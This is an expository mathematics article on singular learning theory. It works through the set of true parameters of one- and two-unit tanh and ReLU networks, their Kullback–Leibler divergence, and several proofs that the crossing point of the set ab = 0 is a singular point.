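# A worked example of a singular set of true parameters in a two-layer neural network

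## The network, its target and the set of true parameters

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the function fit some data. Two quite different settings of the weights can give exactly the same function. In a very small network, one can write down every setting that gives a chosen function, and for some functions these settings form lines or planes that intersect. Textbook statistics assumes that the set of such settings is a single point, so the set's shape affects what one can prove about learning. One or two hidden units are enough to produce such intersections, and with so few units, algebra and a little calculus can answer most questions.

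### The model

A two-layer network has one layer of hidden units between its input and its output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by an input weight b and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by an output weight a. With two hidden units this gives

f(x) = a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x),

and with one unit f(x) = aσ(bx). The letter w stands for all the weights together, so w is a point in the plane for one unit and a point in four-dimensional space for two. Some writers, many of them Japanese, count the input as a layer too and call the same network three-layered, as does Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*.

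Two activation functions appear below. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Halving the input weight of a ReLU unit and doubling its output weight leaves the function unchanged, because 2·ReLU(x/2) = ReLU(x). The same change to a tanh unit alters the function, though only slightly for small x.

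From here on, the network has one input x, uniform on [−1, 1], and its units have no biases (constants added to bx before σ is applied) unless stated otherwise. The target, the function that generates the data apart from noise, is either the zero function or a function that one unit can compute. For tanh units, the one-unit target is α tanh(βx), with α and β nonzero.

### From noisy data to a distance between functions

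Write g for the target and suppose that each observation is y = g(x) + ε, where ε is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of x. A network with weights w becomes a statistical model of such data if one puts f in the place of g. It then assigns to y, given x, the density

p(y|x, w) = (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−½(y − f(x, w))²).

The true density q(y|x) is the same expression with g(x) in place of f(x, w). The usual measure of how far the model is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w), the average of log(q/p) over data from the true distribution. The constants in front cancel, which leaves

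log(q/p) = ½(y − f)² − ½(y − g)².

Now substitute y = g + ε. The first term becomes ½(g − f + ε)², the second ½ε², and their difference is

½(f − g)² − ε(f − g).

The noise has mean zero and is independent of x, so the last term averages to nothing. What remains is half the mean squared difference between network and target:

K(w) = ½E[(f(x, w) − g(x))²] = ¼ ∫ (f(x, w) − g(x))² dx, with the integral running from −1 to 1.

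The second factor of ½ in the ¼ is the density of the uniform distribution on an interval of length 2. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for networks of any depth. Using a noise variance of s² instead of 1 would divide K by s² without changing its zeros.

For the target tanh(x) and the one-unit network 2·tanh(x/2), the halving and doubling example above, K is about 0.0023. After n observations, the expected gap in log-likelihood between truth and model is nK, so it reaches 1 after about 440 observations. For the corresponding ReLU pair, K is exactly zero, so no amount of data can distinguish the two settings.

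The true-parameter set W₀ consists of all weight settings at which the model's distribution equals the true one. It is also the zero set of K. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states the general fact behind this: the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the regression model one can check it directly. If f and g agree on [−1, 1], the integrand is zero and so is K. Conversely, (f − g)² is continuous and never negative, so if it were positive at a single input it would be positive on a short interval around that input, and the integral could not be zero. Hence

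W₀ = {w : K(w) = 0} = {w : f(x, w) = g(x) for every x in [−1, 1]}.

So a question about probability distributions has turned into a question about functions: which weights give this function?

### Agreement on an interval

For tanh units, the restriction to [−1, 1] can also be dropped, because tanh is analytic. A function is analytic if, near each point, it equals its Taylor series at that point. For example, the two-variable function u·eᵛ equals u + uv + uv²/2 + … near the origin and has a similar series at every other point. A function can have derivatives of every order without being analytic. One such function is exp(−1/u²), with the value 0 at u = 0. Its derivatives at the origin are all zero, so its Taylor series there is zero, although the function is nonzero at every other point.

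Let h = f − g be the difference between a tanh network and a tanh target, and suppose h is zero on some interval of inputs. All its derivatives are then zero inside the interval. Suppose the largest such interval ended on the right at a point c. By continuity, h and all its derivatives would be zero at c, so every coefficient of the Taylor series of h at c would be zero. Since h equals that series near c, h would also be zero slightly beyond c, a contradiction. The same argument applies on the left, so h is zero on the whole line. Two tanh networks that agree on any interval thus agree everywhere, and W₀ is the same for every input distribution that covers an interval, even though K changes with the distribution.

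ReLU has a corner at 0, so it is not analytic there. Without biases, the network's values on [−1, 1] still determine it everywhere, because its graph is two straight rays that meet at the origin and those values fix both slopes. With biases, this is no longer true, since ReLU(x − 2) is zero on all of [−1, 1] but positive beyond x = 2.

Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), uses the term functional equivalence class for the set of all weights that give the same function on the whole line. So for tanh networks, W₀ is the functional equivalence class of the target.

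### Analytic sets, submanifolds and codimension

An analytic set is the set of common zeros of one or more analytic functions. For example, in the plane with coordinates u and v, the equations v = 0 and sin u = 0 define a row of isolated points on the u-axis, spaced π apart. The single equation v² + sin²u = 0 defines the same set, and any finite number of equations can be combined in this way by adding their squares. K is similar, since it adds up the squared errors at all inputs and is zero only when every error is zero. A line segment with its endpoints is not an analytic set, because an analytic function that is zero along the segment is zero along the whole line, by the argument of the last section.

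A smooth submanifold is a set that looks flat up close after a smooth change of coordinates. More exactly, around each point of the set there are new coordinates in which the set is where a fixed number of the coordinates are zero. The new coordinates must be smooth functions of the old ones, with a smooth inverse. The circle u² + v² = 1 is an example. Near the point (1, 0), we can use the coordinates s = u² + v² − 1 and t = v, and the circle is then the line s = 0. The same s works near every other point of the circle, though t may have to be chosen differently.

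The codimension is the number of coordinates that have to be zero. It equals the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the set, so the circle has codimension 2 − 1 = 1 and a single point in the plane has codimension 2. Murfet and colleagues describe the easiest case in weight space, where K near a true parameter is a sum c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k² in suitable coordinates, with positive coefficients and k possibly smaller than the number of weights d. Near that point, W₀ is then a submanifold of codimension k, and k is the number of directions in which moving the weights changes the model. Moving them in the remaining d − k directions leaves the model unchanged.

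### Why the inputs are bounded

If K is an analytic function of the weights, its zero set is a finite union of smooth pieces near each of its points. This need not hold if K is merely smooth, since every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function. For tanh units, bounded inputs keep K analytic. Without that bound, K could stop being analytic where an input weight is zero.

The Taylor series of tanh(z) around 0 converges only for |z| < π/2. As a series in b, tanh(bx) therefore converges for |b| < π/(2|x|), and this range shrinks towards nothing as x grows. With |x| ≤ 1 the series converges for |b| < π/2 whatever the input, and one can average it term by term. For the average of tanh²(bx) over the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] this gives

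b²/3 − 2b⁴/15 + 17b⁶/315 − …,

which is a perfectly good power series. If x had a standard normal distribution instead, the same calculation would give

b² − 2b⁴ + 17b⁶/3 − 62b⁸/3 + ….

The high moments of the normal distribution grow so fast that this second series diverges for every b other than 0. The average still has derivatives of every order at b = 0, but it is not analytic there. The same problem occurs outside neural networks. *Guaranteed bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of univariate mixtures using piecewise log-sum-exp* (2016) proves that, for a mixture of two normal distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is smooth in the mixing weight but has a Taylor series with convergence radius zero.

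Normal inputs would not change W₀ for tanh units, since they too cover an interval. But the theory of how K grows as the weights move away from W₀ would no longer apply, because it assumes that K is analytic. For ReLU units, K can fail to be analytic even when the inputs are bounded. Murfet and colleagues compare ReLU(x − b) with ReLU(x) for inputs uniform on an interval around 0 and find that, up to a constant factor, the third derivative of K jumps from −2 to −4 at b = 0.

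### One point, or something else

Classical statistics assumes that the divergence K has its minimum at a single true parameter w₀. Near w₀, K is approximately a quadratic function that increases in every direction, so its matrix of second derivatives at w₀, which equals the Fisher information matrix there, is positive definite. With n observations, weights much further than about 1/√n from w₀ fit noticeably worse. The plausible weights therefore have an approximately normal distribution around w₀, and most of the standard results on estimation error and model choice follow. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls the case with a single w₀ and a positive definite matrix regular, and every other case singular. In the regular case, the expected divergence between the truth and a Bayesian prediction falls like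 d/(2n), where d is the number of weights, a result that Watanabe's 2006 paper dates to between 1920 and 1940. If W₀ contains a line, K does not increase along that line, so the matrix is not positive definite there and the argument does not apply.

In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe wrote that the set of true parameters of a layered network is in general "not a manifold but an analytic set with singular points", rather than a single point. A singular point is one near which the set is not a smooth submanifold. His worked example is the two-unit tanh network with unit noise variance, inputs in a bounded region and the zero function as its target. For weights a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, he gives the set of true parameters as the solutions of two polynomial equations, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0. The paper's main theorem, which concerns Bayesian learning,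 replaces d/2 with a number that depends on the singularities, now usually called the learning coefficient.

The shape of W₀ depends on the target as well as on the network. Suppose the target needs both tanh units, meaning that all four of its weights are nonzero and its input weights are neither equal nor opposite. Then only two kinds of change preserve the function. One can exchange the units, or flip the signs of both weights of a unit, which has no effect because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Farrugia-Roberts credits Sussmann (1992) with the proof that there are no others. So W₀ consists of eight isolated points, and the classical picture holds around each of them. Lines and planes appear when the network has more units than the target needs. Fukumizu (1999) states in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* that the true parameter of a layered model is not identifiable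 if a smaller network can realise the target. For a network with two tanh units, the targets that meet this condition are α tanh(βx), which needs one unit, and the zero function, which needs none. For a network with one unit, only the zero function meets it.

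## One tanh unit and the zero function

The smallest network whose set of true parameters W₀ contains whole lines is a single tanh unit, f(x) = a tanh(bx), with the zero function as its target. The data are then pure noise, y = ε. The network has only two weights, so we can draw all of W₀ in a plane.

### Two lines that cross

A weight setting belongs to W₀ if a tanh(bx) = 0 for every x in [−1, 1]. Put x = 1. Then a tanh(b) = 0, and because tanh is zero only at 0, either a or b must be zero. Conversely, if a or b is zero, the network outputs zero at every input. So

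W₀ = {(a, b) : ab = 0},

which consists of the two coordinate axes. Each axis is a branch of W₀, meaning one of the smooth pieces whose union is the whole set.

On both branches, the unit contributes nothing to the output. On the line a = 0, the unit may respond strongly to the input, but the output weight multiplies that response by zero, so the input weight b can take any value. On the line b = 0, the unit computes tanh(0) = 0 for every input, so the output weight a can take any value. The two lines cross only at the origin, where both weights are zero, and this is a singular point of W₀. Any continuous path from (0, 3) to (3, 0) that never changes the function must pass through the origin.

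A power series gives the same answer and is more useful for larger networks. For small x,

a tanh(bx) = ab·x − (ab³/3)·x³ + (2ab⁵/15)·x⁵ − …,

and a power series that is zero on an interval has only zero coefficients. The single requirement "zero for every x" thus becomes infinitely many polynomial equations, ab = 0, ab³ = 0, ab⁵ = 0 and so on. Washino and Takahashi, in *On the Proof of Lemmata in the Statistical Model*, use this method for networks with two or more units, where they have to work out how many of the equations are really needed. With one unit, the first is enough, because ab is a factor of all the others.

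Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, call this cross the critical set and merge all weight settings that give the same function. The cross then shrinks to one point, the zero function. Off the cross, (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same function, so the four quadrants merge in pairs. The pair with ab > 0 gives all the rising functions, and the pair with ab < 0 gives all the falling ones. The space of functions therefore has two parts that touch only at the zero function.

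### The exact divergence

With the zero function as target, K is half the mean square of the network's output. Since tanh² takes the same values at x and −x, it is enough to integrate from 0 to 1:

K(a, b) = ½a² ∫ tanh²(bx) dx, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so x − tanh(bx)/b has the derivative tanh²(bx). Evaluating it at the two ends gives

K(a, b) = ½a²(1 − tanh(b)/b).

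At b = 0 the fraction reads 0/0, but its limit is 1, so K is zero there, as it should be. For small b, the series given earlier for the average of tanh²(bx) turns this into

K(a, b) = a²b²/6 − a²b⁴/15 + … ≈ a²b²/6.

The relative error of the approximation is about 0.4b². Because this depends only on b, the approximation is good both near the origin and far from it along the a-axis.

*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) takes the same model from a textbook example by Watanabe and writes K as ½a²b²K₀, where K₀ is the integral of (tanh(bx)/b)² from 0 to 1. The inputs there are uniform on [0, 1], which doesn't change K because of the symmetry just used. K₀ is positive for every b, including b = 0, where it equals 1/3. So K is zero exactly when a = 0 or b = 0, which is the cross.

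| a | b | K(a, b) | a²b²/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000166 | 0.0000167 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1660 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1515 | 0.1667 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1192 | 0.1667 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0647 | 0.1667 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0045 | 0.1667 |

In the last five rows the product ab is always 1, yet K falls from 0.166 to 0.0045. At (10, 0.1) the unit operates where tanh is nearly linear, and the network computes almost exactly the line f(x) = x. At (0.1, 10) tanh is saturated for most inputs, and the network computes a step from −0.1 to 0.1, so its output is always within 0.1 of zero.

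The contours of K show this difference. K has the same value at all four points (±a, ±b), so with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, each contour K = k consists of four matching curves, one in each quadrant. For small b, they are close to the hyperbolas ab = ±√(6k). The upper and lower curves keep getting closer together along the horizontal axis, since |b| ≈ √(6k)/|a|. Along the vertical axis, the gap between the left and right curves levels off, because K tends to a²/2 as b grows and |a| therefore tends to √(2k). For k = 0.01, the contour is about 0.024 from the horizontal axis at a = 10. It is about 0.149 from the vertical axis at b = 10 and never gets closer than 0.141.

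Near a point (a, 0) with a nonzero, K grows like the square of the distance from the cross. From the origin along the diagonal a = b = t, it grows only like t⁴/6. K is therefore so small at (0.1, 0.1) that it would take about 60,000 observations for the expected log-likelihood gap to reach 1.

### Adding biases

With a bias c added to the hidden unit, the function becomes f(x) = a tanh(bx + c) and the weight space has three dimensions. The function is zero for every x if a = 0, or if bx + c is zero for every x, which requires b = c = 0. The parameters that give the zero function therefore form the plane a = 0 and the line b = c = 0, which meet only at the origin.

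So the branches no longer have the same dimension. Without a bias, setting b to zero was enough to silence the unit. With a bias, a unit with b = 0 still produces the constant tanh(c), and one has to switch off c as well. For example, at a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, K is ½tanh²(0.5), or about 0.107. The general formula is

K(a, b, c) = ½a²(1 − (tanh(b + c) + tanh(b − c))/(2b)),

which is close to a²(b² + 3c²)/6 when b and c are small. The bias counts three times as much as the input weight because the mean of x² on [−1, 1] is 1/3.

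Next add an output bias d, so that f(x) = a tanh(bx + c) + d. If a and b are both nonzero, f rises or falls throughout and cannot be zero everywhere. If a = 0, what remains is d, which must be zero. If b = 0, what remains is the constant a tanh(c) + d, and this is zero when d = −a tanh(c). In the four-dimensional weight space there are again two branches:

- the plane a = d = 0, with b and c free;
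- the sheet b = 0, d = −a tanh(c), with a and c free.

The plane and the sheet both have dimension 2. On the sheet, the unit can contribute a nonzero constant, which the output bias d cancels. For example, at a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the unit contributes 0.462 and d is −0.462. The sheet is curved because the required d is not a linear function of a and c. It meets the plane along the line a = b = d = 0, where c is free.

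A change of coordinates makes this set look familiar. Replace d by s = d + a tanh(c), which is the network's output at x = 0. One can recover d from s, a and c, so the change is smooth in both directions. The network becomes

f(x) = s + a(tanh(bx + c) − tanh(c)).

At x = 0 the second term vanishes, so s must be zero. The second term is zero for every x exactly when ab = 0. In the coordinates (a, b, c, s), the set is therefore the original cross in a and b, repeated for every value of c. The output bias removes the difference in dimension that the hidden bias created, because it can cancel any constant the unit produces.

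The plane and the sheet are the simplest case of a general theorem by Farrugia-Roberts, who describes the functional equivalence class for any number of tanh units with both kinds of bias. He also proves that if a function needs at most half the available units, at most seven straight segments connect any two of its weight settings without changing the function. Three segments are enough to connect two points on the sheet. The first shrinks a and d to zero in proportion, which leads to the crossing line. The second changes c to its new value, and the third moves out along the sheet to the destination. If the destination is on the plane instead, two segments are enough.

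### Several inputs

With N inputs, b becomes a vector of N input weights and f(x) = a tanh(b·x), where b·x = b₁x₁ + … + b_N x_N. The output is zero for every x if a = 0 or if all N input weights are zero. The first branch has dimension N, since b is free, and the second has dimension 1, since only a is free. They meet at the origin of the (N + 1)-dimensional parameter space. For N = 2, the branches are the same plane and line as in the model with a hidden bias, because a bias is the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

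The result assumes that the inputs fill some region of N-dimensional space. Suppose there are two inputs and the second always equals the first. Then b·x = (b₁ + b₂)x₁, so the unit outputs zero whenever b₂ = −b₁, and the second branch is a plane instead of a line.

More inputs also change the space of functions. It consists of two components joined at a point only when there is one input, although Amari and his co-authors describe it this way for any number. With two or more inputs, one can rotate the vector b to −b without passing through zero, which carries f continuously to −f, so the two parts are connected even without the zero function. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for networks with biases: the functions that need all n tanh units form n + 1 separate components if there is one input and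 one output, and a single component otherwise. In the first case with n = 1, one component contains the rising functions and the other contains the falling functions.

*Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons*, an earlier paper by Amari, Park and Ozeki, describes the functions near zero geometrically. It splits b into its length and its direction, and measures strength by the product of a and that length. With the length held fixed, the possible functions form a cone, where the strength is the distance from the tip and the direction is the position around it. At the tip the strength is zero, and the direction makes no difference to the function. However, holding the length fixed at a positive value rules out b = 0, so this simplified model keeps only the branch a = 0.

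### A target that is not zero

Now go back to one input and no biases, keep the model a tanh(bx), and change only the target, to α tanh(βx) with α and β nonzero. Comparing the coefficients of x and x³ gives

ab = αβ and ab³ = αβ³.

Neither side of the first equation is zero, so we can divide the second by it and get b² = β². If b = β then a = α, and if b = −β then a = −α. Both settings give the target, since flipping both signs doesn't change the function. So W₀ consists of the two points (α, β) and (−α, −β). For the zero function we can't do this division, and W₀ is made up of lines instead.

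For the zero function, the region where K is below a small level k has four arms that extend to infinity. The weights can also go to infinity outside W₀ while K goes to zero. For example, if a = t and b = 1/t², K is about 1/(6t²) for large t. This cannot happen with a nonzero target. Bioli and colleagues prove that if a sequence of tanh networks converges to a function that needs all their units, the weights stay bounded. So for one unit, a small enough K forces the weights to be close to (α, β) or (−α, −β).

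Close to each of these points the contours are approximately ellipses, as in the classical theory, but they can be very thin. For the target tanh(x), the ellipses around (1, 1) are about 13 times as long as they are wide. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the short direction raises K to roughly 0.0018, while moving them by 0.1 in the long direction raises it to only about 0.00001. In the long direction, a increases while b decreases, so the slope ab at the origin changes little. Wei and Lau plot the posterior distribution of (a, b), which describes how plausible different weights are given the data and a prior, for a true parameter off the cross. The distribution is far from normal even with 5,000 observations. Thin, bent contours like these are a likely reason, because the normal approximation holds only once the plausible weights fit into a region where the contours are nearly elliptical, and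 those weights spread much further along the valley than across it.

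## Why the crossing point is not part of a smooth manifold

The true parameters of a single tanh unit, with the zero function as its target, form the cross ab = 0. Near any point other than the centre, the cross looks like a line. Near the centre it does not, and no change of coordinates would make it look like one. Proving this requires an exact definition of "looks like a line".

### Nonsingular and singular points

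A point p of an analytic set S is nonsingular if S is a smooth submanifold near p, meaning that in suitable local coordinates S is the set where some of the coordinates are zero. Otherwise, p is singular. Lebl (2021), in *Segre-Degenerate Points Form a Semianalytic Set*, gives the same definition but requires analytic coordinates instead of smooth ones. The two definitions agree for sets defined by polynomial equations, such as the cross, because such a set is an analytic submanifold near p whenever it is a smooth one, as Diesse (2020) explains in *On singularities of real algebraic sets and applications to kinematics*.

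Near the point (3, 0) of the cross, b must be zero and a is free, so the original coordinates already work as the local coordinates a smooth manifold requires. The same is true near (0, 3), where a must be zero and b is free. Near the origin, neither weight can be the free one, because the condition b = 0 leaves out the vertical line and the condition a = 0 leaves out the horizontal one.

Most points in a set of true parameters are nonsingular, as Kurumadani (2024) notes in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*. The paper uses the split into fixed and free coordinates to calculate learning coefficients at many of these points. On the cross, the origin is the only singular point. For the target α tanh(βx), a network with one unit has no singular true parameters, because W₀ consists of two isolated points, each a submanifold of dimension 0.

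Whether a point of W₀ is singular depends only on the shape of W₀ around it, but the word "singular" is also used in other ways. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) look for singular points in the set of functions that a network can compute, rather than in its weight space. They also warn that singular learning theory often calls a parameter singular when the Fisher information matrix is degenerate there, which is a different property.

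### Taking the point out

Suppose the cross were a submanifold near the origin. Its dimension there would be 0, 1 or 2. It can't be 0, because the origin is not an isolated point of the cross, and it can't be 2, because the cross doesn't contain a disc. The dimension would therefore be 1, so in suitable coordinates the cross near the origin would be a piece of a straight line with the origin in its interior. Removing the origin would split this piece into two separate parts.

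But every neighbourhood of the origin contains part of each of the cross's four arms, and the only way from one arm to another is through the origin. Removing the origin therefore splits the cross within that neighbourhood into at least four pieces, so the cross cannot be a submanifold at the origin.

This proof uses no derivatives. It rules out every change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions, even one with corners and kinks.

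### Velocities

A differentiable path (a(t), b(t)) that passes through the origin at time 0 has velocity (a′(0), b′(0)) there. At any point of a submanifold of dimension d, the possible velocities of paths that stay in the submanifold form a linear space of dimension d, called the tangent space, so sums and multiples of possible velocities are also possible. This is because, in coordinates that make the submanifold flat, a path can move in any direction along the free coordinates and in no direction along the others. Changing back to the original coordinates multiplies every velocity at the point by the same invertible matrix, which maps a linear space to another of the same dimension.

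The paths (t, 0) and (0, t) stay in the cross and have velocities (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the origin. If the possible velocities formed a linear space, they would include (1, 1). But a path with that velocity has a(t) ≈ t and b(t) ≈ t for small t, so a(t)b(t) ≈ t², which is nonzero when t ≠ 0, and the path leaves the cross. More generally, a path that stays in the cross must have a′(0) = 0 or b′(0) = 0, so the possible velocities at the origin also form a cross.

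*Configuration Space Singularities of The Delta Manipulator* (Diesse, 2018) applies the same velocity argument to a machine, a crank and slider. The crank turns about a fixed pivot, and a rod connects its free end to a slider that moves along a straight line through the pivot. If the crank and the rod are equally long, the slider can sit at the pivot when the crank is at right angles to the line. From there, the slider can either move outwards as the crank turns or stay at the pivot while the crank and the rod turn together. These two motions have independent velocities, although the mechanism has only one degree of freedom. Let p be the slider's position on the line and q the position of the crank's end, measured in the same direction. Subtracting one length condition from the other gives p(p − 2q) = 0, whose solutions are again two crossing lines, p = 0 and p = 2q.

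### Gradients

The third proof uses partial derivatives. The gradient of ab is (b, a), which is nonzero at every point of the cross except the origin. Where the gradient is nonzero, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the zero set is locally the graph of a smooth function of one coordinate. So every point of the cross other than the origin is nonsingular.

At the origin, the gradient is (0, 0). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonsingular curves* defines a singular point as a solution of f(x, y) = 0 at which both partial derivatives are zero. It also uses the product rule to show that the gradient of a product vanishes wherever both factors are zero, so a point where two curves meet is always a singular point of the product equation. But this definition depends on the equation as well as the set. The equation b² = 0 describes the a-axis, which is a smooth line, yet its gradient (0, 2b) is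 zero at every point of that line. To prove something about the cross itself, one has to consider every equation it satisfies.

Let f be any smooth function that is zero on the whole cross. Since f is zero along the a-axis, ∂f/∂a is zero at the origin, and since f is zero along the b-axis, ∂f/∂b is zero there too. So the gradient of f is zero at the origin. If the cross were a smooth curve near the origin, one of the flattening coordinates would be a smooth function s that is zero on the cross. The coordinate change has a smooth inverse, so its matrix of derivatives is invertible. The gradient of s is one row of that matrix, so it cannot be zero at the origin. This contradicts the result for f, so the origin is singular.

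### A plane and a line

With a bias c on the hidden unit, the true parameters for the zero function form the union of the plane a = 0 and the line b = c = 0, which meet at the origin. Every neighbourhood of the origin contains points near which this set is a surface and points near which it is a curve. A submanifold has the same dimension throughout a small neighbourhood of each of its points, so the set is not a submanifold at the origin.

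The other arguments also work here. Removing the origin leaves the plane in one piece but splits the line into two, for a total of three pieces. A curve would leave two pieces and a surface one. In the order (a, b, c), a path along the line can pass through the origin with velocity (1, 0, 0), and a path in the plane can do so with velocity (0, 1, 0). No path in the set can have their sum, (1, 1, 0), as its velocity there, because ab would again be about t² instead of zero.

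For the gradients, we need two equations, ab = 0 and ac = 0. Their gradients, (b, a, 0) and (c, 0, a), are the rows of the Jacobian matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of linearly independent rows.

- On the plane, away from the origin, they become (b, 0, 0) and (c, 0, 0), and the rank is 1.
- On the line, away from the origin, they become (0, a, 0) and (0, 0, a), and the rank is 2.
- At the origin both rows are zero, and so is the rank.

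The plane has codimension 1 and the line has codimension 2, so the rank equals the codimension everywhere except at the origin.

If the network also has an output bias, the true parameters are, in suitable coordinates (a, b, c), the cross ab = 0 repeated for every value of c. Two surfaces then cross along a line of singular points. Removing one of these points leaves the set connected, as it would for a smooth surface, because a path can go around the missing point. The crossing can still be detected from velocities, because a path through the point can change a alone or b alone at a nonzero rate, but not both at once. A point can therefore pass the removal test and still be singular.

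### Two smooth lines, one singular set

A union of smooth submanifolds need not be a submanifold. Each of the two lines is smooth, and a path along either runs straight through the origin, but every neighbourhood of the origin meets both lines. Two parallel lines do form a submanifold, because a small enough neighbourhood of any point on them meets only one line. The union can also fail to be a submanifold where two curves touch without crossing. A circle and one of its tangent lines have the same direction at the point of contact, so the velocities there form an ordinary line, but removing that point from a small neighbourhood in the union leaves four parts, whereas a smooth curve would leave two.

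Both branches fit data from the zero function equally well, so any statement about all the true parameters near the origin has to include both.

Using s = ab as a new coordinate turns the cross into the straight line s = 0 near (3, 0), but not near the origin. Near (3, 0), we can take t = a as the second coordinate and recover b as s/t. This fails near the origin because t is zero along the whole vertical line, so all the points (0, b) get the same coordinates s = t = 0. No other choice of t helps, because the gradient of s is zero at the origin.

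Watanabe calculates learning coefficients using resolution of singularities, which rewrites K in new variables that make it simpler near a singular point. However, the map from the new variables to the weights is guaranteed to have an analytic inverse only away from W₀, so it is not a change of coordinates at the singular point and does not make the crossing point part of a smooth manifold.

### Cusps and finite smoothness

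A singular point need not be a crossing. The curve y² = x³ has a cusp at the origin, a sharp tip where its upper and lower halves meet. As t runs over the real numbers, (t², t³) passes through each point of the curve exactly once, and t is the cube root of y, so points on the curve correspond continuously to points on a line. The curve is therefore a topological manifold, and removing the origin splits it in two, as it would a smooth curve.

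On the cusp, x is never negative, so any differentiable path through the origin has a minimum of x there, and x′(0) = 0. Near the origin |y| is at most x, so y′(0) = 0 as well. The only possible velocity at the origin is therefore (0, 0). A smooth curve has a whole line of possible velocities at each point, so the cusp is singular at the origin.

A still milder example from Diesse is y³ = x¹⁰, the graph of y = x^(10/3), which looks like a flat parabola. Removing the origin leaves two parts, and the possible velocities at the origin form the horizontal line, so neither argument shows that the origin is singular. But a smooth submanifold with a horizontal tangent there would be, near the origin, the graph of a function with derivatives of every order. The fourth derivative of x^(10/3) grows like x^(−2/3) near zero, so the origin is a singular point even though the curve has three continuous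 derivatives there.

### A smooth curve whose gradient vanishes

The curve y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ = 0 behaves in the opposite way. Its gradient is (4xy − 4x³, 3y² + 2x²), which is zero at the origin and nowhere else. Yet the curve is smooth there. To see this, substitute y = x²u:

x⁶u³ + 2x⁴u − x⁴ = x⁴(x²u³ + 2u − 1).

For x ≠ 0, the bracket must be zero. Its derivative with respect to u is 3x²u² + 2, which is always positive, so for each real x there is exactly one real solution u(x). By the implicit function theorem, u(x) is analytic. At x = 0, the bracket gives u = ½, while the original equation gives y = 0, in agreement with y = x²u. The whole real curve is therefore the graph of the analytic function

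y = x²u(x) = x²/2 − x⁴/16 + ….

Near the origin it is almost a parabola, with no corner, tip or crossing.

The gradient vanishes at the origin because three smooth branches of the complex curve cross there, although only one of them lies in the real plane. For a given x, the equation is a cubic in y, so it has three complex solutions. The substitution y = x²u finds the solution that behaves like x²/2. To find the other two, we substitute y = xv, which gives x³(v³ + 2v − x) = 0. At x = 0 the bracket becomes v(v² + 2), which has roots 0, i√2 and −i√2. Near the origin, the three branches are therefore close to y = x²/2, y = i√2·x and y = −i√2·x. The last two have no real points there except the origin itself.

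Under the algebraic definition that Shahverdi and colleagues use, a point is singular if its tangent space has a larger dimension than the set. The origin of this curve is singular under that definition, because the gradient is zero there and so doesn't restrict the tangent space. The origin is still nonsingular in the sense that matters for W₀, because the real curve is a smooth submanifold there.

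Diesse proves a criterion that covers all such cases for curves. It requires a smooth parameter t that traces the complex curve once, with a separate parameter for each branch that is itself a curve. Apart from isolated points, a real point is nonsingular exactly when only one real parameter value maps to it and that value is a simple root, meaning that x or y changes at a nonzero rate there.

| Curve | Parts left without the origin | Velocities at the origin | Parametrisation | The origin is |
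|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy = 0 | 4 | two lines | (t, 0) and (0, t) | singular |
| y² = x³ | 2 | only zero | (t², t³) | singular |
| y³ = x¹⁰ | 2 | one line | (t³, t¹⁰) | singular |
| y³ + 2x²y − x⁴ = 0 | 2 | one line | (t³ + 2t, t⁴ + 2t²) | nonsingular |

The gradient at the origin is zero in all four rows. In the last row, the parameter values 0, i√2 and −i√2 all map to the origin, but only 0 is real, and the derivative of x with respect to the parameter is 2 there.

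### When the Jacobian test decides

Suppose that near p the set S consists of the common zeros of analytic functions g₁, …, g_k, and let r be the rank of their Jacobian matrix at p. Let c be the codimension of the largest branch of S through p. In the example of the plane and line, c = 1 at the origin. Then r ≤ c always holds.

If r = c, then p is nonsingular. To prove this, we choose r of the functions with independent gradients. Their common zeros form a submanifold M of codimension r that contains S. Since S has a piece of the same dimension as M, the remaining functions are zero on an open part of M. They are analytic, so they are zero on all of M near p, so S equals M there.

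If r < c and the list of functions is complete at p, then p is singular. Complete means that every analytic function f that is zero on S near p can be written as h₁g₁ + … + h_k g_k, where h₁, …, h_k are analytic. Because every g is zero at p, the gradient of f at p is a linear combination of the gradients of the g's, so the gradients of all such f span only r dimensions. If S were a submanifold of codimension c near p, there would be c coordinate functions that are zero on S and have independent gradients at p, which is impossible when r < c.

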